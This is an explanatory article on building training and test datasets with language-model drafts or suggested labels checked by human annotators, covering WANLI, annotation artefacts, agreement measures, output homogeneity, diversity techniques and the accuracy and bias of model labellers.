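# Training data drafted or labelled by language models and checked by people: quality, annotator bias and cultural skew

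## What model drafting with human checking is

Model drafting with human checking is a way to build datasets, which are collections of examples for training or testing AI models. A large language model writes examples or proposes labels for them, and people accept, correct or reject the result. A label is the answer a model should learn to give for an example.

An early dataset of this kind was built for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether, given one sentence (the premise), another (the hypothesis) must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be either (neutral). For one item, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the premise "It is the only source of continuous electric power for the city" and the hypothesis "The power plant is very important for the city". Nothing tied "it" to the power plant, so a reviewer replaced the pronoun with "The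 power plant" and labelled the pair an entailment.

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) list this pair among such repairs in *WANLI*. Two people reviewed each pair, and the researchers kept a rewording only if both reviewers had reworded the pair. Of the 107,885 pairs that remained after review, 102,885 became the training set. The researchers then used this set to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, an existing language model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

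An annotator is a person who labels examples. A reviewer is an annotator who decides what happens to a model's output. A draft is an example as the model wrote it, before a person checks it.

### Two arrangements and four decisions

The model may write the example itself, as GPT-3 did with the power plant, or only label text that already exists. In *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini models labelled British car adverts, marking each phrase that named a feature of the car, such as "cruise control". University students then added features the models had missed and split phrases that combined two features. A suggested label is one that a model proposes and a person may keep or change. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses an older name for the practice, pre-annotation.

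When a model labels existing text, such as a car advert written by a seller, only the labels can be wrong. If the model also drafts the text, the draft may be clumsy, describe something impossible or closely resemble many other drafts. A reviewer who looks at one draft at a time is unlikely to notice the repetition.

Some projects use language models both to draft text and to label it. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (Altinok, 2025) presents a collection of Turkish datasets. For the inference task, a language model was given labels and wrote a hypothesis to fit each one. For other tasks in the collection, the model proposed labels for sentences from Turkish news sites, Wikipedia and forums.

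A reviewer can accept a draft or suggested label, edit the text, change the label, or discard the item. Projects differ in which of these they allow. The reviewers for *IndicIFEval* (2026), a test of instruction-following in 14 Indic languages, could only accept or discard a prompt. The project had only one native speaker per language, and the ban on rewriting kept that person's taste out of the text. Altinok's reviewers could correct labels, fix small spelling errors and reject awkward Turkish, but could not otherwise change the wording.

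In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), three crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, checked only two of the model's variants of each original item. They gave each variant one of the three inference labels or marked it "invalid" if it was ungrammatical or unnatural. If the majority gave both variants the same label as the original, the researchers kept every variant; otherwise they threw out the whole group. Many drafts therefore entered the dataset without being reviewed.

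Liu and colleagues let reviewers edit pairs but asked them to keep changes minimal. In pilot rounds without that limit, reviewers had often rewritten pairs into the stock patterns people use when they write examples from scratch.

How often reviewers change or reject model drafts varies widely. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, had 27 annotators from eight Southeast Asian countries check inference pairs that GPT-5.2 had written. The annotators changed 8.89% of the labels and flagged 1.48% of the samples for quality problems. Altinok asked a model for 10,890 ungrammatical variants of textbook sentences, and reviewers discarded about 39% of them. A low rate can result from either good drafts or inattentive reviewers.

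### Why researchers stopped asking people to write every example

In the 2010s, researchers usually paid crowdworkers to write inference datasets. For SNLI, a widely used dataset from 2015, workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always picking the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more kinds of writing, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

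The clues came from the workers' habits. Workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to write something that followed from the premise. They added a purpose or a cause to write something merely possible, and used "nobody" or "no" to contradict the premise. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. Some of the habits probably came from the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

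Researchers call such a pattern an artefact, meaning something in a dataset that lets a model predict the label without the reasoning the task should test. An artefact distorts what the dataset measures and what models learn from it, even if each example is correct. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three inference systems, and the best scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. Some of those items may be harder, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the systems relied on such artefacts.

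Workers also left individual traces in the examples they wrote. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined who wrote each example in three datasets. One worker had written 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A model fine-tuned to identify the writer from the text recognised that worker's examples with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. When the researchers tested models on writers absent from the training data, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for all five groups of writers, by up to 23 points.

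Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers simply set harder questions. For each of the most productive writers, they moved a small share of that writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, so difficulty was not the main problem. The change was marginal in MultiNLI, which is far larger and less dominated by a few people.

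Slower, more skilled writers might have repeated themselves less, but they cost more. In *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) gave this cost as a reason to have a model write the first draft. They also expected editing to be faster than writing.

### From correcting tags to correcting drafts

Evidence from linguistics had long supported that expectation. The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text in which every word has a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or adjective. Its annotators corrected the output of an automatic tagger, and its makers reported in 1993 that tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting the tagger's output, produced twice as much disagreement and had an error rate about 50% higher.

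Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, tested how accurate a tagger has to be before correcting its output saves time. They trained eight versions of a tagger on between 10 and 37,990 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and had two annotators correct the output. One annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand and 2.5 minutes to correct the best tagger's output. The other went from 11.5 minutes to 2.5. The hand-tagged round came later, so practice does not explain the saving. Only the worst tagger slowed the work significantly. A tagger trained on 50 sentences, which mistagged almost a fifth of the words, saved about as much time as the best one.

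The effect on quality was mixed. With the best tagger's suggestions, the less accurate annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1%, while the more accurate annotator's barely changed. With suggestions from the 50-sentence tagger, the more accurate annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, through slips so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed a lapse in concentration. This annotator made scattered mistakes when working by hand, but more systematic ones when correcting the best tagger, such as marking past participles as adjectives, which the tagger also tended to do. This shift is what one would expect from anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement. Two annotators and 25 sentences per condition are too few to establish the size of any of these effects.

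Unlike taggers, which could only label text, large language models could write it. Yuan and colleagues used one to draft biographies of fictional people in 2021, and Liu and colleagues used one to draft inference pairs in 2022.

By 2025 and 2026 the method was common. Altinok's Turkish collection has about 165,000 training pairs for natural language inference alone, with hypotheses written by a model. *MER-Bench* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to internet memes. Gemini models identified the emotion in a gloomy or angry meme, then planned and produced a happier or calmer version, and people revised or removed the failures. MER-Bench and SEA-NLI are test sets, so mistakes in them distort scores, whereas mistakes in training data can change how a model behaves.

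### How researchers measure agreement

A new dataset has no answer key, so its makers usually ask two or more people to label the same items and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can flatter them, since two people who pick at random between two labels will match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

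Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each kept their usual mix of labels but ignored the examples. Suppose they agree on 80% of items and chance would give 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the annotators achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. When one label is much more common than the others, chance agreement rises, and the same 80% agreement gives a lower kappa. Liu and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.60 for the pairs that both reviewers labelled without editing, and called it substantial.

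Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of annotators and can give partial credit for near misses. Altinok reported an alpha of 0.91 for Turkish grammar judgements with four annotators per sentence. Ventirozos and colleagues calculated both kappa and alpha when pairs of students matched phrases in car adverts to entries in the maker's catalogue, a task where one phrase can have several correct entries. The students made identical selections 52.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.641 and an alpha of 0.556. Comparing one project's kappa with another's alpha is therefore a poor way to rank the two projects.

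Neither number measures correctness, because two annotators can make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when both annotators saw the same suggestions.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. Many of the papers left out agreement values, and many also left out how the annotators trained for the task and how well they knew the language. The auditors used a language model to extract these details after finding that it matched their own settled answers about as well as two people matched each other (an alpha of 0.606 against 0.585).

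Anyone who trains a model on pairs like the one about the power plant relies on a chain of such decisions, and needs to find out whether the data is right, whose judgement it records, and what a model learns from it.

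## How a model drafts new examples

Projects that draft examples with a language model usually choose some existing examples as patterns, put them in a prompt, sample several drafts and use a program to discard the obviously bad ones. People then review the rest. WANLI, the inference dataset that contains the power-plant pair, is an early and well-documented case. Liu and colleagues drafted it with GPT-3 in November 2021, starting from MultiNLI, whose hypotheses were written by crowdworkers.

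### Choosing the seeds

A seed is an existing example that serves as the pattern for new drafts. Liu and colleagues wanted seeds that models do not learn easily, since most MultiNLI examples are easy. To find them, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI for five epochs (passes through the training data) and looked at the probability the model gave each example's correct label.

This probability soon became high and stayed there for most examples. It stayed low for some, and for others it swung from one epoch to the next. Researchers call the examples with large swings ambiguous, although a person may find them clear. Earlier work had found that training on ambiguous examples makes models more robust, and Liu and colleagues took the most ambiguous quarter of each label class as their seeds. They left out MultiNLI's telephone transcripts because drafts that imitated them needed too much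 repair.

One seed example had the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect". The label was entailment, because two shares that make up a whole must add up to 100 percent.

This way of choosing seeds requires a large labelled dataset and a model already trained on it, and many projects have neither. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) drafted training data in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili, by putting ten randomly chosen human-labelled examples into the prompt. A project can usually collect ten examples even in languages with little labelled data.

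### Building the prompt and sampling drafts

A single seed may not make its pattern clear, so Liu and colleagues added four similar examples with the same label. They used RoBERTa to turn each example into a vector, a long list of numbers, and picked the four whose vectors were closest in direction to the seed's, as measured by cosine similarity. These examples tended to share the seed's reasoning more than its subject. For the seed about defects, they included a pair about federal funding in six American states and in the other 44, and a pair in which summer crowds are inferred from advice to visit in any other season.

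The prompt included an instruction to write another pair with the same relationship and listed the five examples in order of increasing similarity to the seed, which came last. A linking word between premise and hypothesis marked the label: "Implication" for entailment, "Possibility" for neutral and "Contradiction" for contradiction. From the prompt about shares of a whole, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". This could work even if GPT-3 was not good at inference problems, because it only had to continue a pattern.

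A language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next word from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different drafts. Liu and colleagues sampled five drafts for each seed. They restricted GPT-3 to the most likely words that together made up half the probability, a setting that favours fluent but conventional text. The drafting run cost $678.

### Filtering by program

Five drafts for each seed would have made 490,880, but the researchers skipped any output that lacked a separate premise and hypothesis. They then used simple rules to filter the rest. These rules removed 79,278 drafts, more than a fifth of those remaining, because the hypothesis repeated the premise, and another 4,732 because they copied an example from the prompt. They also removed drafts that contained phrases from the instructions or had a sentence shorter than five characters.

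Next, Liu and colleagues wanted to keep the drafts that were ambiguous in the same sense as the seeds. They could not measure this directly, because the drafts had no confirmed labels and had played no part in RoBERTa's training. Instead, they went back to the copies of the model saved after each epoch, ran every copy on each draft, and calculated an estimate:

estimated max variability of x = maximum over labels y of [standard deviation over epochs e of pₑ(y | x)]

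Here pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the copy saved after epoch e gives to label y for draft x. For each of the three labels, the formula calculates the standard deviation of this probability across epochs, which measures how far it spreads around its average. The largest of the three values is the draft's score. If the probability of entailment over five epochs is 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and no other label varies more, the draft scores about 0.28. If every label's probability hardly moves, the score is close to zero.

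The researchers checked the estimate on 3,928 MultiNLI examples held out of training. It correlated at 0.53 with the variability measured when the model did train on them, so it is a fairly rough guide. A muddled sentence could also score high, because it could make the predictions vary as much as a subtle one. The filter kept the higher-scoring half of the drafts, with equal numbers for each intended label.

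| Stage of WANLI | Examples |
|---|---|
| Seeds from MultiNLI | 98,176 |
| Drafts in the right format | 372,404 |
| Left after the simple rules | 287,241 |
| Left after the variability filter | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by people | 118,724 |
| Kept in the dataset | 107,885 |

Two reviewers checked each draft, and either could reject it. They rejected about 9% of the drafts they reviewed and revised only 3.54% of those they kept. When neither reviewer revised a draft but they labelled it differently, the researchers picked one of the two labels at random.

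Other projects choose filters for the errors they expect. Pecher and colleagues asked the model that wrote each draft whether the draft was acceptable, for example whether it was entirely in the right language, and checked a subset by hand. This takes little work, but a model may well miss its own mistakes. For *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) produced 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages, far too many for people to read. One program identified the language of each draft and another measured repeated words, though filters like these cannot detect false statements in fluent text. Together, the two programs removed less than 2% of the drafts for most task types, but 17% of the translations out of English. The worst case was Assamese, where the model often wrote Bengali.

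For some tasks, the drafts need repairs before anyone can use them. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models draft data for four tasks. The drafts for sentiment and emotion classification were well formed. For parsing, the model had to write a sentence and a tree showing which word depends on which. Fixes to relation labels affected about 2% of the relations, while structural fixes to make the trees valid affected about 28%.

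### What a model learned from WANLI

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa-large on WANLI and another on MultiNLI, which is about four times larger. They compared the two on eight test sets that came from neither dataset, and the WANLI model scored higher on all eight.

On HANS, which tests whether models predict entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3%. On Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool existing models, it rose from 32.4% to 41.1%, which is still poor for a choice among three labels. Gains on the other test sets ranged from about 2 to 29 points.

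The new drafts and the reviewers' labels must together have added something that the original MultiNLI examples lacked, because size and selection do not explain the result. When the researchers cut MultiNLI to WANLI's size by keeping only its most ambiguous examples, the resulting model scored 74.9% on HANS and 32.7% on Adversarial NLI, well below the model trained on WANLI on both tests. WANLI's advantage also held for T5, which has a different design and played no part in choosing seeds or filtering drafts.

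On MultiNLI's development set, however, the WANLI model scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the model trained on MultiNLI. Some of this gap may come from artefacts in MultiNLI, which help on test items from the same source and which a model trained on WANLI has had less chance to learn. WANLI's different mix of labels may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues concluded that a MultiNLI score is not a definitive measure of ability, but the drop still matters to anyone whose text resembles MultiNLI. Training on both datasets kept the MultiNLI score within about a point of the original but lost much of the gain on HANS, where accuracy fell to 82.0%.

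The experiment cannot show which step mattered most, because testing each variation, such as leaving out the neighbours or changing the prompt, would have meant paying people to review a new dataset. Lago and colleagues have since applied the same measures of learning difficulty to drafts from newer models. They found that selecting training examples by these measures affects drafted and human-written data differently, so a selection rule that works on one may not work on the other.

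### Old artefacts and new ones

Crowdworkers' habits had made it possible to guess many MultiNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. Liu and colleagues tested for the same problem in WANLI and in a MultiNLI sample of the same size, with equal numbers of each label in both. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 41.6% right on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. Random guessing would get about 33%, so drafting and review removed roughly half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

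Similarity in meaning between premise and hypothesis was also a weaker clue to the label in WANLI than in MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the more similar the two are, the more likely the hypothesis is to be an entailment, and contradictions are the least similar. In WANLI, similarity barely distinguished neutral pairs from contradictions.

Drafting also introduced new artefacts. Words such as "second" and "was" correlated with particular labels in WANLI, for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues suspected the prompts, which used a different linking word and different examples for each label. The premise alone also helped to predict the label, and a classifier that saw nothing else scored 42.9%. This can't happen in MultiNLI, which pairs each premise with a hypothesis for every label. WANLI was also more skewed than MultiNLI towards places in Europe and North America.

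The seeds were balanced across labels, but after review only 15% of WANLI's examples were contradictions. GPT-3 often failed to copy the contradiction pattern, probably because it had learned from text whose sentences mostly agree with each other. It was also worse at copying more abstract patterns than simple transformations. Liu and colleagues had foreseen that drafts might stray from their prompts, so they treated every draft as unlabelled. If they had given each draft its seed's label, many of the supposed contradictions would have been mislabelled.

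### Why drafts resemble one another

Language models produce repetitive examples because they tend to generate likely text, and the likeliest answer to a prompt is usually a typical one. Crowdworkers also repeat themselves, but they do so because they are in a hurry.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When the researchers mapped the answers by meaning, most fell into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They then gave each model 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, although answers to the same request would always be more alike because they share a subject. A sampling method designed to increase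 variety still left 61% of pairs above 0.8.

In fiction, models also reuse character names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives the example of Elara, which Google's Gemma models use repeatedly.

Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. One explanation is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that the people who make these comparisons favour familiar text. A model trained on their choices therefore learns to write more typical text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a related result, in which earlier fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40 to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers to the same question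 had the same meaning. Many such questions have only one good answer, however, so some of that uniformity is harmless.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how similar answers were after each stage of training in four open models. Answers were already very alike after the first stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions from example answers. Preference training made them only slightly more alike.

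They then took a base model, one that has only learned to continue text, and fine-tuned it on about 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. When they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data, and it used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of later answers. When the added metaphor was implausible, such as time as a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor for the model to pick up the image.

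These experiments covered five topics and one small model, but they make it hard to blame preference training alone. The two explanations are compatible, since people's taste for the familiar could strengthen a tendency the model had already learned from the text it was trained on. The tendency is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied output than the human text they are supposed to match. Fine-tuning on that text brought variety closer to the human level, whether it had been too low or too high.

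### Making drafts more varied

The simplest remedy is to ask for many drafts at once. WANLI's five samples per seed were independent, so GPT-3 could write nearly the same pair twice. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers in one reply, each with its probability. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with a plain request for all the answers in one prompt. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities on the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from listing the answers together.

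#### Varied attributes

Another approach is to change the prompt from draft to draft. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrPrompt, a method for drafting data to train topic classifiers. A simple prompt might ask for a New York Times article about the federal budget. AttrPrompt adds a randomly chosen subtopic, length, style and location. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their possible values, and the researchers picked the best. They also had ChatGPT remove subtopics that would fit another class equally well.

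With the simple prompt, the sample articles about the federal budget all began in Washington, with the government passing or proposing a budget. AttrPrompt produced articles about Germany, Mexico and Japan. The real articles in this class were more unusual than either set. One was about Detroit's emergency manager asking the city's creditors to accept a small fraction of what they were owed.

AttrPrompt made the drafted text more varied, but it remained less varied than real text. The average similarity between two drafted Reddit posts on the same topic fell from 0.82 with simple prompts to 0.47 with AttrPrompt, while real posts scored 0.26. The vocabulary of the drafted news articles barely grew, from 20,600 different words to 21,400, compared with 70,800 in the real ones.

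Although the improvement was partial, AttrPrompt needed only 5% of the simple prompt's budget for querying ChatGPT to produce equally good training data. Variety seems to have been responsible, because when Yu and colleagues fixed every attribute at the value that had worked best on its own, the trained classifier did much worse than with random values.

#### Personas

Some projects tell the model to write as a particular person, such as a public-relations manager. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested how much this increases variety. They measured how much a compression program could shrink each set of texts. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower compression ratio means more variety. Two collections of instructions written by people scored 2.58 and 2.47, while two written by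 models using personas scored 2.84 and 3.20.

The researchers also gave two large models 100 creative-writing tasks, with and without personas. The models had to write answers about as long as a human's, because longer texts tend to score as more repetitive. Detailed personas lowered DeepSeek-V3's ratio from 2.29 to 2.20, and one-phrase personas lowered it to 2.24. Llama's ratio fell from 2.57 to 2.51 with either kind. A separate measure of similarity in meaning hardly changed for either model. Personas seem to change the wording a little and the ideas very little, and the small gain from detailed descriptions hardly justifies the extra work.

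#### Source texts

A retrieved document gives the model material it might not have come up with by itself. In *CultureSynth*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined five library classification systems into 12 broad topics and 130 narrower ones, and had GPT-4 expand these into an average of more than a thousand keywords per language. For each keyword, a program retrieved Wikipedia pages in English and the target language. A language model then extracted facts from the pages, wrote a question about each fact and answered it.

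Native speakers of seven languages checked 120 question-answer pairs in each. They rated about 99% of the answers as high quality and 96% of the questions as clear, but only 84% of the questions as culturally relevant, with a low of 67% in Korean. A source page evidently helps keep answers accurate but does not ensure that the questions are culturally relevant.

Chitale and colleagues also drafted examples from Wikipedia pages in the target language for tasks such as creative writing and dialogue. For reasoning tasks, they translated English data. They fine-tuned two models on the resulting dataset, *UPDESH*, and compared them with copies trained on three other multilingual datasets. The copies trained on *UPDESH* did best on seven of 12 tests for one model and eight for the other, with the clearest gains in writing and translation. The other datasets relied heavily on translation from English,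 so this compares *UPDESH* with other cheap methods, not with text that native speakers wrote from scratch.

#### Several models and deduplication

Using several models to write the drafts also helps somewhat. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either one model or four, and those trained on four sources predicted human-written text better. But different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between models, so drafts from four models are much less varied than drafts from four independent writers would be.

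After drafting, a program can remove near-duplicates. Lago and colleagues scored every pair of drafts by dividing the wording the two shared by all the wording that appeared in either. They kept a set of drafts in which no pair scored above 0.4. They also removed drafts that nearly copied a human-written example. This method finds repeated wording but not repeated ideas, so two differently phrased metaphors about time as a river would both remain.

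### How drafts compare with human-written data

Schaffelder and Gatt compared human and model answers to the same questions, from a collection called Dolly. The human answers scored 89.2 for variety in wording and the models' answers 79.6. The difference in variety of meaning was much smaller, 0.97 against 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vocabulary of the human answers also grew faster as the text got longer.

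Length may explain part of the gap in wording, since the models' answers were about three times as long. When Kambhatla and colleagues limited the length of answers to writing tasks from the same collection, Llama came close to the human level of repetition and DeepSeek-V3 was less repetitive than people. Greater variety is also useful only if it improves the training data, and results on that depend on the task.

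Model-drafted examples come closest to matching human-annotated data when the task has clear categories and conventional language. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used drafts in varied styles to train classifiers that recognise what a user wants, such as booking a table. These classifiers reached 86% to 93% of the accuracy of those trained on human-annotated data, depending on the classifier and dataset. Varying the style made it harder for the classifiers to rely on superficial clues.

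*RadAnnotate* (2026) trained models to mark findings in radiology reports. Models trained only on reports that a language model had drafted using retrieved material typically scored within 1 to 2 F1 points of models trained on expert-annotated reports. The gap was clearest for findings that a report states are definitely present, which doctors describe in many ways. For these findings, the models trained on drafts marked too much.

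Informal text is harder to imitate. Yu and colleagues trained the same classifier on ChatGPT's drafts and on real text from four sources, with the following accuracies in per cent:

| Source | Simple prompts | Varied attributes | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit posts | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| StackExchange posts | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

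Varying the attributes almost closed the gap for news but left a gap of 16 to 21 points for the other three sources. These results come from the ChatGPT of 2023, and current models would probably do better. But news articles still follow conventions that a model can easily reproduce, while people on Reddit write about almost anything in almost any style.

Pecher and colleagues found that model-drafted examples could match human-labelled ones when a project had very few of either. As the numbers grew, human-labelled examples kept improving the trained models, while the benefit of drafts soon levelled off. The researchers attributed the levelling off to the drafts' lower variety.

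The small models fine-tuned on these drafts often outperformed the much larger model that had written them. The gains were largest for recognising users' intents, up to 40 points in languages with little data. They were smallest for sentiment, the task of telling positive text from negative, where the small models never beat the large model, which was already good at this common task.

Making drafts more varied does not always make them as useful as human-written data. For *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made drafts at seven levels of variety for two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They fine-tuned three models on each set and measured how well the models predicted human-written answers and endings. More varied drafts generally gave better results, but human-written data gave better results than the drafts at every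 level.

For question answering, even the most varied drafts covered only a small part of the range found in human-written examples. For stories, the drafts were more varied than the human ones but differed in length and content, so the extra variety did not match the variety in human stories. The measure favours human data because a model scores lower for writing in a different style, even if the story is good. It is more suitable for projects that want to reproduce human writing than for those that only need correct answers.

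Mixing model drafts with human-written examples can help or hurt. When Zhu and colleagues replaced a tenth of the human-written examples with drafts, the models got worse on both tasks. When they kept about 2,200 human-written question-answer pairs and added drafts, the models improved, although one got worse once drafts made up about 80% of the data. Adding drafted stories made the models gradually worse. Yu and colleagues added ChatGPT's drafts to the full set of real text, and accuracy rose by between 2 and 9 points on all four sources. In *RadAnnotate*, adding 30% drafted reports slightly lowered performance on three of four types of finding. A project that already has good human-written data should therefore train with and without the drafts before including them.

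## How a model labels existing texts and which labels a person checks

When the texts already exist, a project needs only labels. The project team usually turns the guidelines it would have given to people into a prompt, adds a text, and asks a language model for a label. The prompt may also ask the model to rate its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. The team then accepts some labels and sends others to people to check.

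Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli drew attention to this approach in 2023, when they reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers at labelling tweets and news articles. One task was to decide whether a tweet framed content moderation as a problem. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling text for social science. Of these, 85 recommended using language models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded the need to validate the model.

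### Turning guidelines into a prompt

Annotation guidelines written for people rarely contain everything an annotator needs, because new annotators also practise on examples and learn from corrections. A model has to get that knowledge from its prompt or its training.

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, had GPT-4o mark disease names in medical abstracts and sort them into four types. One type was the modifier, a disease name that describes something else, as "diabetes" does in "diabetes clinic". A name counted as correct only if its exact wording and type both matched the experts' labels. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.36 with a short prompt that named the task and the types, and 0.46 with the full guidelines.

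The researchers then had GPT-4o label five abstracts, study its mistakes and revise the guidelines, which brought the score to 0.50. When a person revised the guidelines using the model's error report, the score reached 0.58. This was still far below the target of 0.8, which the researchers based on the lowest agreement between the collection's human annotators.

The person's revision mainly helped GPT-4o tell the types apart, though not all of them. For modifiers, F1 rose from 0.22 with the original guidelines to 0.51, but for phrases that name several diseases at once it fell from 0.42 to 0.07. Some mistakes occurred because the experts' labels depended on knowledge outside the guidelines. GPT-4o often skipped "tumor", one of the most common disease names in the collection, which can mean a mass rather than an illness. The experts had marked it because the medical vocabulary they used lists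 "tumor" and "cancer" as names for the same disease.

### How closely model labels match people's

On some tasks, a language model adds little to simple methods. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether listings from two shops described the same product. It scored an F1 of 0.948, while a rule that counted shared words scored 0.950. The model was more useful for finding products listed under the wrong manufacturer, where it scored 0.833 and a rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the product title scored 0.721. The model did better because it could use background knowledge, such as that "SYMC" stands for Symantec. Shrestha created the wrong listings by swapping manufacturers at random, so real errors would probably be harder to find.

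Shrestha also tried to improve the matching prompt by telling the model to rely on shared product codes. On a trial set of 67 earlier mistakes and 50 earlier correct answers, the new prompt fixed 28 mistakes and introduced one. On all 2,194 pairs, however, F1 fell to 0.914. The trial set contained most of the model's mistakes but few of its roughly 2,090 correct answers. One new mistake per 50 correct answers would mean about 42 in the full set, more than the 28 fixed. A random trial set would have given a more accurate estimate of the new prompt's effect.

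The model also gave the same answer 99.7% of the time on average across five runs on 200 pairs. Like agreement between people, this consistency does not show that the labels are right.

The language of the texts also matters. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Each model chose from six labels, including "offensive", "harassment" and "violence". GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of only 42.4% in the category for politicians, and larger models were not reliably better than small ones. The researchers also told each model to label the same comment as annotators of different identities, such as a woman or a man. An unbiased model would give the same label each time, but the study found widespread bias of this kind. The labels also depended strongly on how the prompt was worded. Some of the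 difficulty probably comes from overlap between the labels, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A model's score also depends on whose labels count as correct. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied sentences from TED talks that express a feeling, judge a person's behaviour or assess a thing. The human labels came from 24 linguistics students and one trained linguist. The students did not agree well, and the models' labels came closest to the trained linguist's, with an F1 of 0.77 after fine-tuning. A project that used only the students' labels might have blamed the models for the students' inconsistency. But one linguist's labels for 440 sentences are also a narrow standard for such a subjective task.

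### Whether a model follows the definition in the prompt

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses an example to explain why a model's own idea of a concept can conflict with the one in the prompt. In an online game, "you are awful at this" may count as toxic because it insults another player, but it may not count as hate speech, because it does not attack a protected group.

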